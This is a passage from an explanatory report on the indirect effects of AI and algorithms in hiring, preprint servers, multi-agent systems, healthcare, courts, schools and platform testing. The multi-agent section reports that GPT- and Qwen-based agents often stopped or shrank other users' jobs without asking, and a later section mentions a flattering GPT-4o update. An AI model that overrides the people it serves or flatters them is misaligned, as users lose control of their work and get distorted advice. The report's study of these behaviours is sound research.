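It is less clear how much worse hiring became. Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which letters carried no information. Employers in the simulation hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, which left employers very slightly better off despite the weaker hires, and workers worse off. Cui and colleagues examined actual outcomes in the five months after the tool's launch and found no change in overall hiring, pay or job completion, though they call this result preliminary. The two findings are compatible because letters on the real site still carried some information.

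### Papers that arrive faster than people can read them

Scientists share new papers on preprint servers, websites that publish research before other experts have formally reviewed it. The largest, arXiv, relies on volunteer moderators to check submissions. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026), written for arXiv, explains that there used to be a practical limit to how fast people could produce papers, and moderators only had to restrain the few who far exceeded it. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, then almost doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. That month's papers generated almost 9,000 support requests.

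On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, which it described as a stopgap while it improves its procedures. Rejected papers count towards the total. The rule restores some of the incentive to be selective, since a researcher with ten finished drafts now has a reason to send the best two. But it doesn't discourage someone who has only one or two poor papers from submitting them.

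That month arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The limit may still have had an effect, because the total might have been higher without it. But at two papers each, that many submissions would require at least 21,076 submitters, so the growth can't come only from a small number of people flooding the site. A limit per person can't stop the total from rising as more people submit. Co-authors can also take turns submitting, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out, because the limit applies only to the person who submits the paper.

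Avasthi (2026) objects that the rule makes the pace of published science depend on volunteers' time, when AI can now help a researcher get from a question to a result in days. That is a fair complaint on behalf of productive scientists, but moderators have to look at a paper before they know whether a productive scientist wrote it. SocArXiv, a server for social science, had already run short of moderators' time. Its director, Cohen (2026), writes that it turned away most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025 to reduce their workload.

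### What writers held back by language gain

Easier writing helps some strong candidates who used to look weak. Many workers on Freelancer.com live in countries where English isn't the main language, and a good programmer may write English slowly and badly. In the study by Cui and colleagues, workers whose earlier letters were least tailored improved most with the tool. The researchers also cite work on a similar website, where older writing software without generative AI helped workers find jobs and left employers just as satisfied.

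Galdin and Silbert's results suggest why correcting someone's English need not mislead an employer. Before ChatGPT, employers favoured letters that dealt with the details of the job, but placed no measurable value on a group of more general qualities that included clear English and a professional tone. Software that only polishes a worker's own letter therefore leaves most of the useful information in place. That information is lost when software reads the job post and writes the reply, because the employer can no longer tell whether the worker has read the post.

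The simulation may also overstate the damage to hiring for this group. The model estimates ability partly from the effort people put into their applications, so it could underrate a capable programmer who struggles to write in English. If AI then helped that person get work, the model would score the fairer result as worse.

In science, arXiv's limit of two submissions a month preserves much of the benefit of AI. Authors can still use AI to support their research, and someone who needs its help to write up one sound paper in English is unlikely to need more than that.

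### Personal agents that share a resource

AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for someone, can also interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested what happens when each person has their own agent but they all depend on the same limited resource. It compared teams of separate agents, which could message each other, with a single agent that served everyone. It used tasks that current models can handle individually, so that failures would reflect poor coordination.

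The table gives results for one of the five models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.

| Shared resource | Measure of success | Separate agents | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of finished work, compared with the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Programmers' queue for a software release | Value of released work, compared with the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Appointments at a full clinic, when patients gave details over several calls | Urgent patient booked in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70% | 85% |

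As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything to manage the computing budget fell from 66% to 10%. By contrast, agents based on OpenAI's GPT models and on Qwen often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking. Teams usually achieved more in the runs where this happened, so a company that judged its agents only by total output could end up rewarding them for overriding other users.

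When agents at the clinic failed a patient, they often had the information they needed. In 80% of the cases where Opus 5 agents failed a patient whose details had come in over several calls, one of the agents had all the relevant facts by the end. Many agents offered a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. Communication didn't reliably help, and Opus 5 teams did better when they couldn't message each other and had only the shared calendar and patient notes.

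In a fourth setting, assistants put together a group's food order or booking, and one person had a particular request, such as eating early because of medication. A single agent met the request about twice as often as a team did. In almost every team, a member sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it reached that agent's working memory before the agent acted in only 47% to 67% of cases. A designer who checked only that messages had been sent would have missed the fault.

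Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting. For the computing budget, they raised the score by adding an agent that had no jobs of its own and was told to put the most valuable work first. With four or eight users, the team then did better than the single agent. Clearer booking instructions raised the Opus 5 teams' overall success at the clinic from 71% to 95%. For group orders, the researchers blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. When they reran failed Opus 5 attempts, 73% succeeded with this block, compared with 46% without it.

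The researchers built these scenarios so that not everyone could have what they wanted, and set the value of each job themselves. Real users may disagree about whose work matters most, and someone whose job ranks low might prefer an agent that fights for it. Strangers' agents may also have no common employer to appoint a leader or rewrite their instructions.

Agents can also coordinate badly because they are too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine agents running the same model saw the same record of past results and each chose between two options. Groups running one model, Sol, completed an average of 6.00 tasks. When each agent also received a different private number, the average rose to 7.25, apparently because the agents no longer all reasoned their way to the same choice. When all nine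 received the same number, it fell to 5.12. Different numbers also helped groups running Gemini, but those running Haiku chose the same option every time.

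## Automated advice in hospitals, courts and classrooms

Hospitals, courts and schools often use AI to advise someone who still makes the decision or does the work, so the system's effects depend on how people use it. Designers of such systems tend to assume, sometimes wrongly, that records measure what they appear to measure, that the person receiving the advice will check it well, and that people keep their skills when a machine helps them.

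### Medical costs as a measure of illness

Many American health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs, and use commercial algorithms to find them. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used algorithm that gave each patient a risk score. Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

The algorithm used past records to predict the cost of each patient's care, which the designers treated as a proxy for need. Sick people usually cost more to treat, and hospitals keep careful records of what they bill. But Black patients had less access to care, so health systems spent less on them than on equally ill white patients.

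Suppose each chronic illness leads to $2,000 of care a year for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients, and a hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted costs reach $8,000. A white patient qualifies with four illnesses, but a Black patient needs five. The predictions are correct for both patients, so a team that checked them against actual bills would find nothing wrong.

According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. The disparity arose even though the algorithm didn't use race. A competent team could have found it before launch by comparing the scores with the diagnoses and test results in the same patients' records.

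The algorithm's manufacturer confirmed the finding on its own data. Working with the researchers, it found that predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced the bias by 84%. In 2024 the US health department adopted a rule requiring health care providers to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination in tools that support care decisions. The rule focuses on tools that use inputs such as race, sex and age, but this algorithm was biased because it predicted cost. Neither the correction nor the rule shows how many hospitals have stopped using cost to measure need.

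### Too much trust and too little

Designers often rely on a doctor or judge to catch a program's mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without adequate checking, makes the doctor or judge less likely to catch them. It can lead people to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because the machine didn't flag it. People can also distrust a program too much and reject advice that is better than their own judgement.

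Suppose a program gives yes-or-no advice on 100 cases and is right in 90 of them. The table shows how three people might use it.

| How the person uses the advice | Cases overridden | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts all of it | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides ten cases at random | 10 | 82 on average |
| Overrides only the ten mistakes | 10 | 100 |

An organisation that only counts how often staff override automated advice can't tell careless checking from perfect checking. When a judge overrides a recommendation to release a defendant before trial, it is also hard to tell whether that was a mistake, because nobody finds out whether the defendant would have returned to court.

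### How Kentucky's judges used risk scores

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant can go home before the trial and on what conditions, such as paying bail. Kentucky has used a formula to estimate defendants' risk since 1976, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis. The American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform* explains that the state made its use mandatory in 2011, with the explicit aim of reducing the number of people in jail.

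The law professor Megan Stevenson studied the reform's effects. The Intercept (2020) reports that the reform had an effect at first, especially for defendants with low or moderate scores, but that more than half of that effect had disappeared by the start of 2016. "Judges were going back to their prior ways," Stevenson said. Nobody oversaw how judges used the scores, and judges faced no penalty for ignoring them.

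The economist Alex Albright found that judges in Kentucky responded to more than the information a risk formula gave them. They could already see defendants' risk scores when the state added recommendations, so the recommendations provided no new information about risk. If advice works only by improving judges' predictions, adding recommendations should have made no difference. But if following a recommendation protects a judge from blame, judges should have become more lenient with lower-risk defendants.

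Lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 50%, which supports the theory that recommendations change judges' incentives. When a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but it harms the judge less if the decision followed official advice. Albright describes this as "cover". A needless detention is much harder for the public to notice. A designer who thought of the recommendations only as information would have missed what seems to be their main effect.

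These results are compatible with Stevenson's, because a recommendation can make judges more lenient when it is introduced even if part of the effect later wears off.

Albright also found that judges overrode lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk score. Judges see details of a case that the score leaves out, so this difference doesn't by itself prove prejudice. But it shows that people who get the same recommendation from a formula may still be treated unequally if someone else decides when to follow it.

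An override can also reflect a disagreement about aims. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) studied the sentencing of people convicted of serious crimes in Virginia. Judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, but the researchers found no robust evidence that this reduced reoffending. One reason was that judges were often lenient with young defendants. Youth raises the risk of reoffending, and therefore the score, but courts have long treated it as a reason for mercy. A judge can accept the prediction and still think a 19-year-old deserves a shorter sentence.

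Judges also appear to use risk scores for several purposes. For *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, Esthappan (2025) interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to deal with competing pressures from the institutions around them. A score can make a decision look more legitimate, but errors in the score can undermine that legitimacy. The interviews show how judges explain their use of scores, but not how often each motive determines a decision.

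### What happens to skill when a machine helps

Even a conscientious person can't check advice well without the necessary skill. In her 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained how automation can erode that skill. She was writing mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated as much as they could because they thought human operators were unreliable. The designers left operators to watch the machinery and take over when it failed.

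People are poor at watching closely for long periods when almost nothing happens. They also lose skills they don't practise, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring a machine may be out of practice when it fails. The machine tends to fail in unusual cases that its designers couldn't automate. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

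A study of colonoscopy suggests that something similar could happen in medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. Software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how doctors at four Polish centres performed without this software before and after they began using it regularly. It compared 795 unassisted examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 from the three months after.

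Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of those they examined without it afterwards, according to the medical publisher HMP Global Learning Network. That is 60 fewer patients per 1,000, with a plausible range of 16 to 105. Fortune (2025) reports that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and suspected that doctors had come to rely too much on the software.

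The study was not a randomised trial of regular AI use, so something other than AI could have caused the fall. Patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, so a younger group of patients would have lowered the detection rate, but the researchers still found a decline after adjusting for age and sex. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. The number of colonoscopies had risen sharply, and busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time.

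Even with AI, doctors in the later period found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before the software arrived. Either they had lost more skill in three months than the software could make up for, or the patients or working conditions had changed. But the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* describes the results of a study by Okumura and colleagues as a reassuring sign that doctors may learn from such software over time.

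The Polish study therefore gives hospitals a reason to check for loss of skill, but it does not reliably estimate how much of that loss AI causes. A stronger study would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, then compare how well the two groups perform without it.

### Higher practice scores and lower exam scores

Students are still building their skills, so a tool that does their work may stop them from learning. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested this in mathematics lessons. The study took place at a large Turkish high school with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes, according to PsyPost. In four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, some students practised with an ordinary version of OpenAI's GPT-4, some with a version that gave hints rather than answers, and some without AI.

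KQED, an American public broadcaster, reports the results compared with students who had no AI:

| Type of help | Practice problems solved correctly | Later test without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% more | 17% lower |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% more | No difference |

A school that judged the tools by practice scores would have considered both a great success. Asking the students wouldn't have helped much, since those with the ordinary chatbot didn't think they had learned less. Bastani and colleagues conclude that students tried to use the chatbot as a "crutch". Restricting the chatbot to hints largely removed the harm, but students who practised with hints did no better on the test than those who practised alone.

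*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) describes a similar gap in a course on mathematical proofs. The researchers gave 75 randomly chosen students access to an AI system before the other 78. The first group scored 2.56 points higher on homework. On an exam without AI, their adjusted score was 2.47 points lower, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

AI helps students learn in many experiments. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students without AI improved by about one standard deviation after a single learning session, and those with AI improved by roughly a quarter more. The advantage faded over time, and some students with AI may have broken the rules on the first test. But 14 other studies found an average benefit of 0.19 standard deviations, so the harm in the Turkish school isn't typical.

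The way teachers use AI may matter more than whether students have it. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) reports that test scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations when instructors designed their own ways of using AI in their courses. The estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.59. It is reassuring that students typically took the tests in person with pen and paper, where AI couldn't do the work for them.

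### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials published in 2026 tested AI tutors in ordinary schools and universities. *Teaching with Gemini* (Google and Fab AI, 2026) covers one in Sierra Leone, and *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports one in Tennessee. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues, 2026) evaluates the University of Maryland's trial of its own assistant.

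| | Sierra Leone | Tennessee | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,763 in 12 junior secondary schools | Pupils behind in maths at 18 middle schools | 2,379 undergraduates |
| Place in the course | Part of half of all maths lessons | A chat window in daily remedial sessions | An optional tool on the course website |
| Use | 69% used it for at least 12 hours | 96% tried it, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days | About 15% tried it |
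| Comparison group | Ordinary lessons | Usual remedial teaching, often with other software | The same or similar courses without the tool |
| Effect in standard deviations | +0.26 on a maths test after eight weeks | +0.06 to +0.08 on a maths test over a school year | −0.37 in final grades, among sections of the same course |

In Sierra Leone, teachers made the tutor part of the lesson. They introduced each topic, had pairs of pupils work through a task with Google's chatbot, Gemini, and then led a discussion of what the pupils had learned. Guiding questions appeared in 76% of the tutor's messages and direct solutions in 2%. The researchers had expected much lower use, because only about 5% of people typically take up a new educational tool when it is optional.

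The pupils in Tennessee had to attend their sessions but could ignore the tutor, Khanmigo, while they practised on the Khan Academy website. They messaged it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake, and only 14.5% of their messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. In January 2026 Khan Academy made the tutor open automatically, but this had no detectable effect on how often pupils messaged it. "The issue is that most students don't use it that way," Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, meaning as a good tutor.

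Khanmigo's designers anticipated that a chatbot might do pupils' work for them, so they made it withhold answers. But a tutor that waits for questions relies on pupils to notice that they are confused, put the problem into words and want to solve it. Pupils who are behind in mathematics may find this especially hard.

Adding a human tutor may not be enough to get pupils to use an AI program. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) reports two trials of an AI reading program in which nearly half of the children working independently never used it, despite having time set aside for it. Adding a human tutor to encourage them increased use by only one to four minutes a week. In *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) found the most promising results when they built AI help into exercises that pupils had to master, but the gains on a later test were only marginally significant.

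Neither trial isolated the AI's effect, and differences between the comparison groups may also explain part of the gap in results between Sierra Leone and Tennessee. In Sierra Leone, where qualified teachers are scarce, the trial compared ordinary lessons with a package of tablets or computers, work in pairs, planned discussions and AI. In Tennessee, many pupils in the comparison group already used maths software, and the gains were similar to those from Khan Academy without an AI tutor.

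The gains in Sierra Leone also varied widely, and the strongest pupils benefited most, although Google wants such tools to help those who are behind. The effect was 0.195 standard deviations larger for each standard deviation increase in a pupil's starting score. If that relationship is linear, a pupil who started one standard deviation above average gained about 0.45 standard deviations, while a pupil who started one standard deviation below average gained about 0.06.

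Maryland's result is the hardest to interpret. Students with access to the assistant got lower grades and took part much less in online course activities, a difference of 0.90 standard deviations. Nearly three-quarters of their requests were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on their own work. Students who can ask a chatbot might stop reading course pages and joining discussions.

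But in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, the education professor Brendan Bartanen (2026) points out that only 15% of students used the assistant. If they accounted for the whole fall in grades, their grades would have dropped by about 2.5 standard deviations on average, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the bottom 1%. That is hard to believe, especially since about 40% of users had only one session.

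The assistant might have affected other students indirectly, for instance if instructors changed how they taught. The result could also be due to chance, because only 30 instructors took part and a few strict markers in one group could have affected it. The fall of 0.29 standard deviations across all courses was also less certain than the fall among sections of the same course. Only two instructors ended the term with the assistant set to guide students towards an answer instead of supplying it, so the trial provides little evidence about AI tutoring of that kind.

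The trial didn't settle the assistant's effect on grades, but it was still useful to the university because it showed that most students would ignore the tool. According to Barshay (2026), in *Same researcher, opposite results*, Maryland was considering the assistant for all 40,000 of its students when its provost, Jennifer King Rice, asked for a study first. Rice, who co-wrote the study, told Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, that there were no clear findings, and the university has delayed the wider launch.

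Barshay also describes a tutor called Goblins, which was available to about 6,000 middle school pupils in Arizona. Teachers chose the problems, and pupils could talk aloud to a cartoon version of their teacher. The half of pupils who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher in mathematics than similar pupils who used it less or not at all. Because pupils were not randomly assigned to use the tutor, the more motivated ones may have practised more. But the figures fit the evidence from Sierra Leone that pupils use a tutor more when teachers build it into their work.

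### Dividing the work in breast screening

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women tested a system whose designers had decided in advance how radiologists and AI would share the work. Two radiologists normally examine each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the trial, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

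Reading lower-risk examinations once instead of twice saves work because most examinations are low-risk. With 100,000 examinations, the usual method of reading each one twice requires 200,000 readings. If 10% have a risk score of 10 and are still read twice, the new method requires 90,000 readings for the lower-risk examinations and 20,000 for the rest, a reduction of 45%. The trial's interim results showed a reduction of 44%.

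Gommers and colleagues published the full results in *The Lancet* in January 2026. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings, some of which a radiologist may have missed, were 12% less common in the AI group. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial's main purpose was to establish that the new method was not appreciably worse.

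A person still read every mammogram, and the riskiest ones got a second reader, so the design didn't depend on radiologists deciding when to pay attention to the software. The study also compared the whole arrangement with ordinary screening, which means any automation bias would count against the new arrangement. If radiologists had trusted low scores too much, more cancers should have appeared between screenings.

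But these radiologists had learned to read mammograms without AI, and the trial measured how well they worked with it. To check for the loss of skill that Bainbridge described, hospitals could regularly have radiologists read old mammograms, whose outcomes are known, without the software.

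## Why second-order effects are hard to foresee

The Swedish screening trial tested an entire screening workflow and ran long enough for researchers to count the cancers that appeared between screenings. Most changes to a feed or a chatbot get a much shorter and narrower test. A/B tests work well for measuring a change's direct effects on the people who receive it, but they often miss second-order effects, which may appear late, affect people outside the test group, or begin only when everyone has the change.

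### What an A/B test misses

Some effects take longer to appear than an A/B test lasts. Suppose a change makes people use an app 2% more but raises the share who quit each month from 1% to 1.5%. After three months, when even a long test has usually ended, total use is still 0.5% higher in the group with the change. Towards the end of the fourth month, total use in that group falls below that of the group without the change, and after a year it is 4% lower.

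A longer test doesn't help if nobody records the outcome that matters. The platform that ran the sleep-reminder campaign had data on how late people watched videos but not on how they slept, and OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o measured whether users liked the model but not whether it flattered them. Some outcomes also affect people who don't use the product, such as someone whose partner has asked a chatbot for advice about their quarrel.

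Interference occurs when one person's treatment in an experiment affects another person's outcome. The usual analysis of an A/B test assumes this doesn't happen. Suppose 100 writers on a platform each get 100 views, and the company tests a boost on half of them. Readers have no more time than before, so the boosted writers rise to 110 views and the others fall to 90. The test shows a gain of 22%, but when the company boosts everyone, each writer goes back to 100 views.

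Nandy, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021) explain in *A/B Testing for Recommender Systems in a Two-sided Marketplace* that a simple test that randomises readers instead of writers can measure how a new ranking affects the people who read posts, but not how it affects the people who write them. If half of the readers have the new ranking, every writer's audience includes readers with each version, so no writer experiences what would happen if all readers had the new one.

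### A change tried on 1% of users

The same mixture can hide how publishers adapt to a new formula. In a hypothetical group of 100 publishers, 80 write calm articles and 20 write heated ones. Under the old formula, a calm article gets 100,000 views and a heated one gets 80,000. If every user had the new formula and no publisher changed what it wrote, a calm article would get 80,000 views and a heated one 160,000. Total views would be the same in both cases.

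If s is the share of users with the new formula, a calm publisher that switches to heated articles gains:

change in views = 100,000 × s − 20,000

| Users with the new formula | Views of a calm article | Views of a heated article | Change from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100,000 | 80,000 | −20,000 |
| 1% | 99,800 | 80,800 | −19,000 |
| 20% | 96,000 | 96,000 | 0 |
| 50% | 90,000 | 120,000 | +30,000 |
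| 100% | 80,000 | 160,000 | +80,000 |

When a test gives the new formula to only 1% of users, even a publisher that knew the formula exactly would lose by writing for it, so the test measures only how the formula re-ranks existing articles. Heated articles make up 17% of what people read under the old formula and 33% in the test group. The team might consider that acceptable and launch the new formula.

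A calm publisher that switches to heated articles then doubles its views. If 60 of the 80 calm publishers switch, heated articles make up 89% of what people read. The publishers don't benefit as a group, because if all 100 wrote heated articles, each would get 96,000 views, fewer than a calm publisher had at the start.

A bigger test would make publishers adapt sooner, but it would also spoil the comparison. Suppose half of users had the new formula and the same 60 publishers switched. Users on the old formula would then also be choosing from mostly heated articles, and 76% of what they read would be heated. The test would show a difference of 13 percentage points between the groups, although the new formula had raised the share of heated articles by 72 points for users who had it and by 59 points for those who didn't.

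Real publishers learn what works by trial and error, and many care about more than views. But the incentive is similar in any small test, including those Facebook ran before its 2018 change.

### Tests that catch more

A company can randomise publishers instead of users. *Producer-Side Experiments Based on Counterfactual Interleaving Designs for Online Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ba, 2023) describes a method developed at LinkedIn. The software ranks every item twice, once as if everyone had the old version and once as if everyone had the new one. It then merges the two lists so that each publisher's items appear close to where that publisher's assigned version would put them. Even if only a few publishers are in the test, they have nearly the same incentive to adapt as they would if everyone had the new version.

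An experiment with merged lists can reverse the conclusion of earlier tests. *Seller-Side Experiments under Interference Induced by Feedback Loops in Two-Sided Platforms* (2024) describes a change to advertising recommendations at the Chinese company Tencent. The new system raised the predicted scores of advertisements that had earned more clicks or sales than expected and lowered the scores of those that had earned fewer. Simulations and preliminary tests consistently showed a benefit, but the merged-list experiment estimated a strongly negative effect. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to interference from feedback loops.

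To measure slow effects, a company can keep a holdout group, a random set of users who don't receive a change until months or years after everyone else. Twitter, for example, began keeping a group with roughly chronological feeds in 2016. Engineers have to maintain an old version of the product for the holdout group, and its members go without any real improvements. If the group misses hundreds of changes, the company learns their combined effect but not which one caused the harm. Holdouts also don't prevent interference. In the earlier example, a holdout user would have the old formula but would still read articles written for the new one.

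Testing whole communities solves more of this problem, because friends, local newspapers and local politicians all experience the change together. The main cost is precision. People in the same town resemble each other and share the same news, so each extra person adds less information. A standard formula gives the number of independent people that a test is worth:

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

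Here N is the number of people in the test, m is the number in each town, and ρ is the share of the variation in the outcome that comes from differences between towns. With 10 million people in 100 towns of equal size and a ρ of 0.001, the test gives about as much information as a test on 99,000 independent people. If ρ is 0.01, the equivalent number is about 10,000, which is enough to detect a large effect but not the tiny ones that platforms usually look for.

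Communities also overlap online. Nandy and colleagues point out that experiments on clusters of connected users lose statistical power as the connections between producers and consumers become denser. A national newspaper would have little reason to change its articles for a test in one town. It would have a reason if the test covered the whole country, but an election or a recession could easily affect that country and not the one it is compared with.

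### How well experts predict behaviour

A company could ask experts on behaviour to predict the many effects that experiments miss, but the experts' record suggests that it should be cautious about their answers.

A megastudy tests many treatments at once on one large sample, using the same measure of success for all of them. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) argues that researchers know surprisingly little about which ways of changing behaviour work best, because a typical study tests one idea. In a megastudy published in 2021, Katherine Milkman and colleagues tried to get 61,293 members of an American gym chain to exercise more. Thirty scientists, working in small teams, designed more than 50 four-week programmes.

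*Megastudies Improve the Impact of Applied Behavioural Science* reports a test of 54 four-week programmes to encourage gym visits. The best one offered small rewards for returning after a missed workout and raised weekly visits by 27%. Outside judges failed to predict which programmes would work best. Only 8% of the programmes had a measurable effect after the four weeks ended. Gym attendance is familiar and easy to count, so people's responses to a new kind of AI system are probably harder to forecast.

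*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists’ forecasts of societal change* (Grossmann, Rotella and colleagues, 2023) reports two tournaments in which teams of social scientists received past data and forecast society-wide trends in areas such as political polarisation, life satisfaction, racial bias and the mood of social media posts. On average, they did no better than simple statistical models, such as one that assumed a figure would stay at its historical average. They also did no better than the combined forecasts of 802 members of the public.

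These tournaments tested forecasts of trends, which depend on everything that happens in a society. An expert who can't predict next year's level of polarisation could still be good at predicting what one change to a product will do. Forecasts were more accurate when the scientists had expertise in the subject, worked across disciplines, used simpler models and relied on past data. A company that wants a forecast should therefore look for someone who has studied the behaviour in question and ask what happened in similar cases.

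### Simulated human subjects

Language models may be better forecasters than people in some settings, and they are much cheaper to consult. In 2024 Luke Hewitt and colleagues asked GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear match. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) notes that GPT-4 also did well on unpublished studies, so it wasn't simply remembering results, and that it was often more reliable than human experts. Another 2024 test, *Can large language models help predict results*, found that GPT-4 predicted the overall results of a complex behavioural research project about as well as a group of experts.

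Predictions can correlate highly with the true effects and still be the wrong size. If a model predicts effects of 2, 4 and 6 points and the true effects are 1, 2 and 3, the correlation is perfect but every prediction is double the true effect. Someone could rely on this model to choose the most promising of three messages, but not to decide whether a harm is small enough to accept.

More recent work has tried to make the simulated answers more realistic. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained models on 2.9 million responses from 210 past experiments. On studies left out of the training data, their best model matched the spread of human answers 26% better than the same model without this training, and 13% better than GPT-4o.

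In *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026) repeated three experiments on foreign-policy decisions with simulated people. One experiment tested whether people like a proposal less when it comes from an adversary. The simulated people decided alone or in small groups, where they either discussed the question as equals or advised a leader. The simulation matched the direction of the human results in all three individual experiments and in five of six comparisons between groups. Adding simulated answers to an unrepresentative human sample sometimes improved the estimate of an effect's size. The main comparisons used GPT-4o, so newer models may do better.

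But Zhu and colleagues also cite evidence that language models misrepresent how widely people's answers vary and how subgroups differ. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* reports that the models have blind spots about gender, ethnicity and social norms. These weaknesses matter because an AI system may harm only a small group. Suppose a change to a chatbot makes 98% of users better off by 1 point on some scale and 2% worse off by 30 points. The average user gains 0.38 points, so a simulation could predict the average correctly without revealing the harm.

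The groups in these experiments also had fixed members and rules. After a launch, publishers, rivals and users adapt for months, and researchers have few experiments on that process to check a simulation against. In one comparison that Zhu and colleagues cite, groups of simulated people settled on an answer sooner than human groups did. A simulation with this fault might miss disagreements that would later change the outcome.

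More social science would help, but it wouldn't be enough. Simulations are a low-effort way to identify effects to look for, and a specialist may know of a similar case that went badly. But developers still have to watch what people do after a launch, and by then the system may be hard to change.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at the University of Aston in Britain, described this problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. His dilemma is that a technology is easiest to change before anyone knows its effects. The argument has three premises, the last of which is usually left unstated:

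1. People cannot predict a technology's effects on society until it is well developed and widely used.
2. By then, the technology is so entrenched that changing it is expensive, difficult and slow.
3. Controlling a technology's effects requires knowing them while it is still easy to change.

If all three are true, there is no good time to act.

Tests and forecasts have limits, as experience with medical software shows. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the developer's tests but performed far worse in hospitals.

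However, some second-order effects can be identified early. Facebook employees predicted that extra weight on emoji reactions could favour controversial posts. Comparing the hospital algorithm's scores with patients' diagnoses would have revealed its bias before launch. Designers can often foresee the kind of effect even when they can't foresee its size, which may be enough for them to decide what to measure.

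The second premise seems less true of software than of the roads and power stations of 1980. OpenAI withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update within days. But reversing a code change doesn't always undo its effects, such as X users' choices of whom to follow or people's attachment to GPT-4o. A company can also become entrenched, for instance when its teams' targets depend on the old design.

The third premise treats knowledge and power as either present or absent. In practice, knowledge grows with use while power declines, and there may be a period when designers have enough of both. Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that are easy to correct, so that decision-makers can recover from being wrong. Designers can lengthen this period by releasing a system slowly, measuring its effects early and keeping a working alternative. This doesn't help with harms that are irreversible from the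 start, such as a death.

### Assessment before release

One response to the dilemma is to make companies look for harm in advance. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* that a platform must consider how the design of its recommender system influences these risks, and then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce them.

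In May 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, fined the online marketplace Temu €200 million for an inadequate assessment. It was only the second fine under the DSA, and the largest so far, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults:

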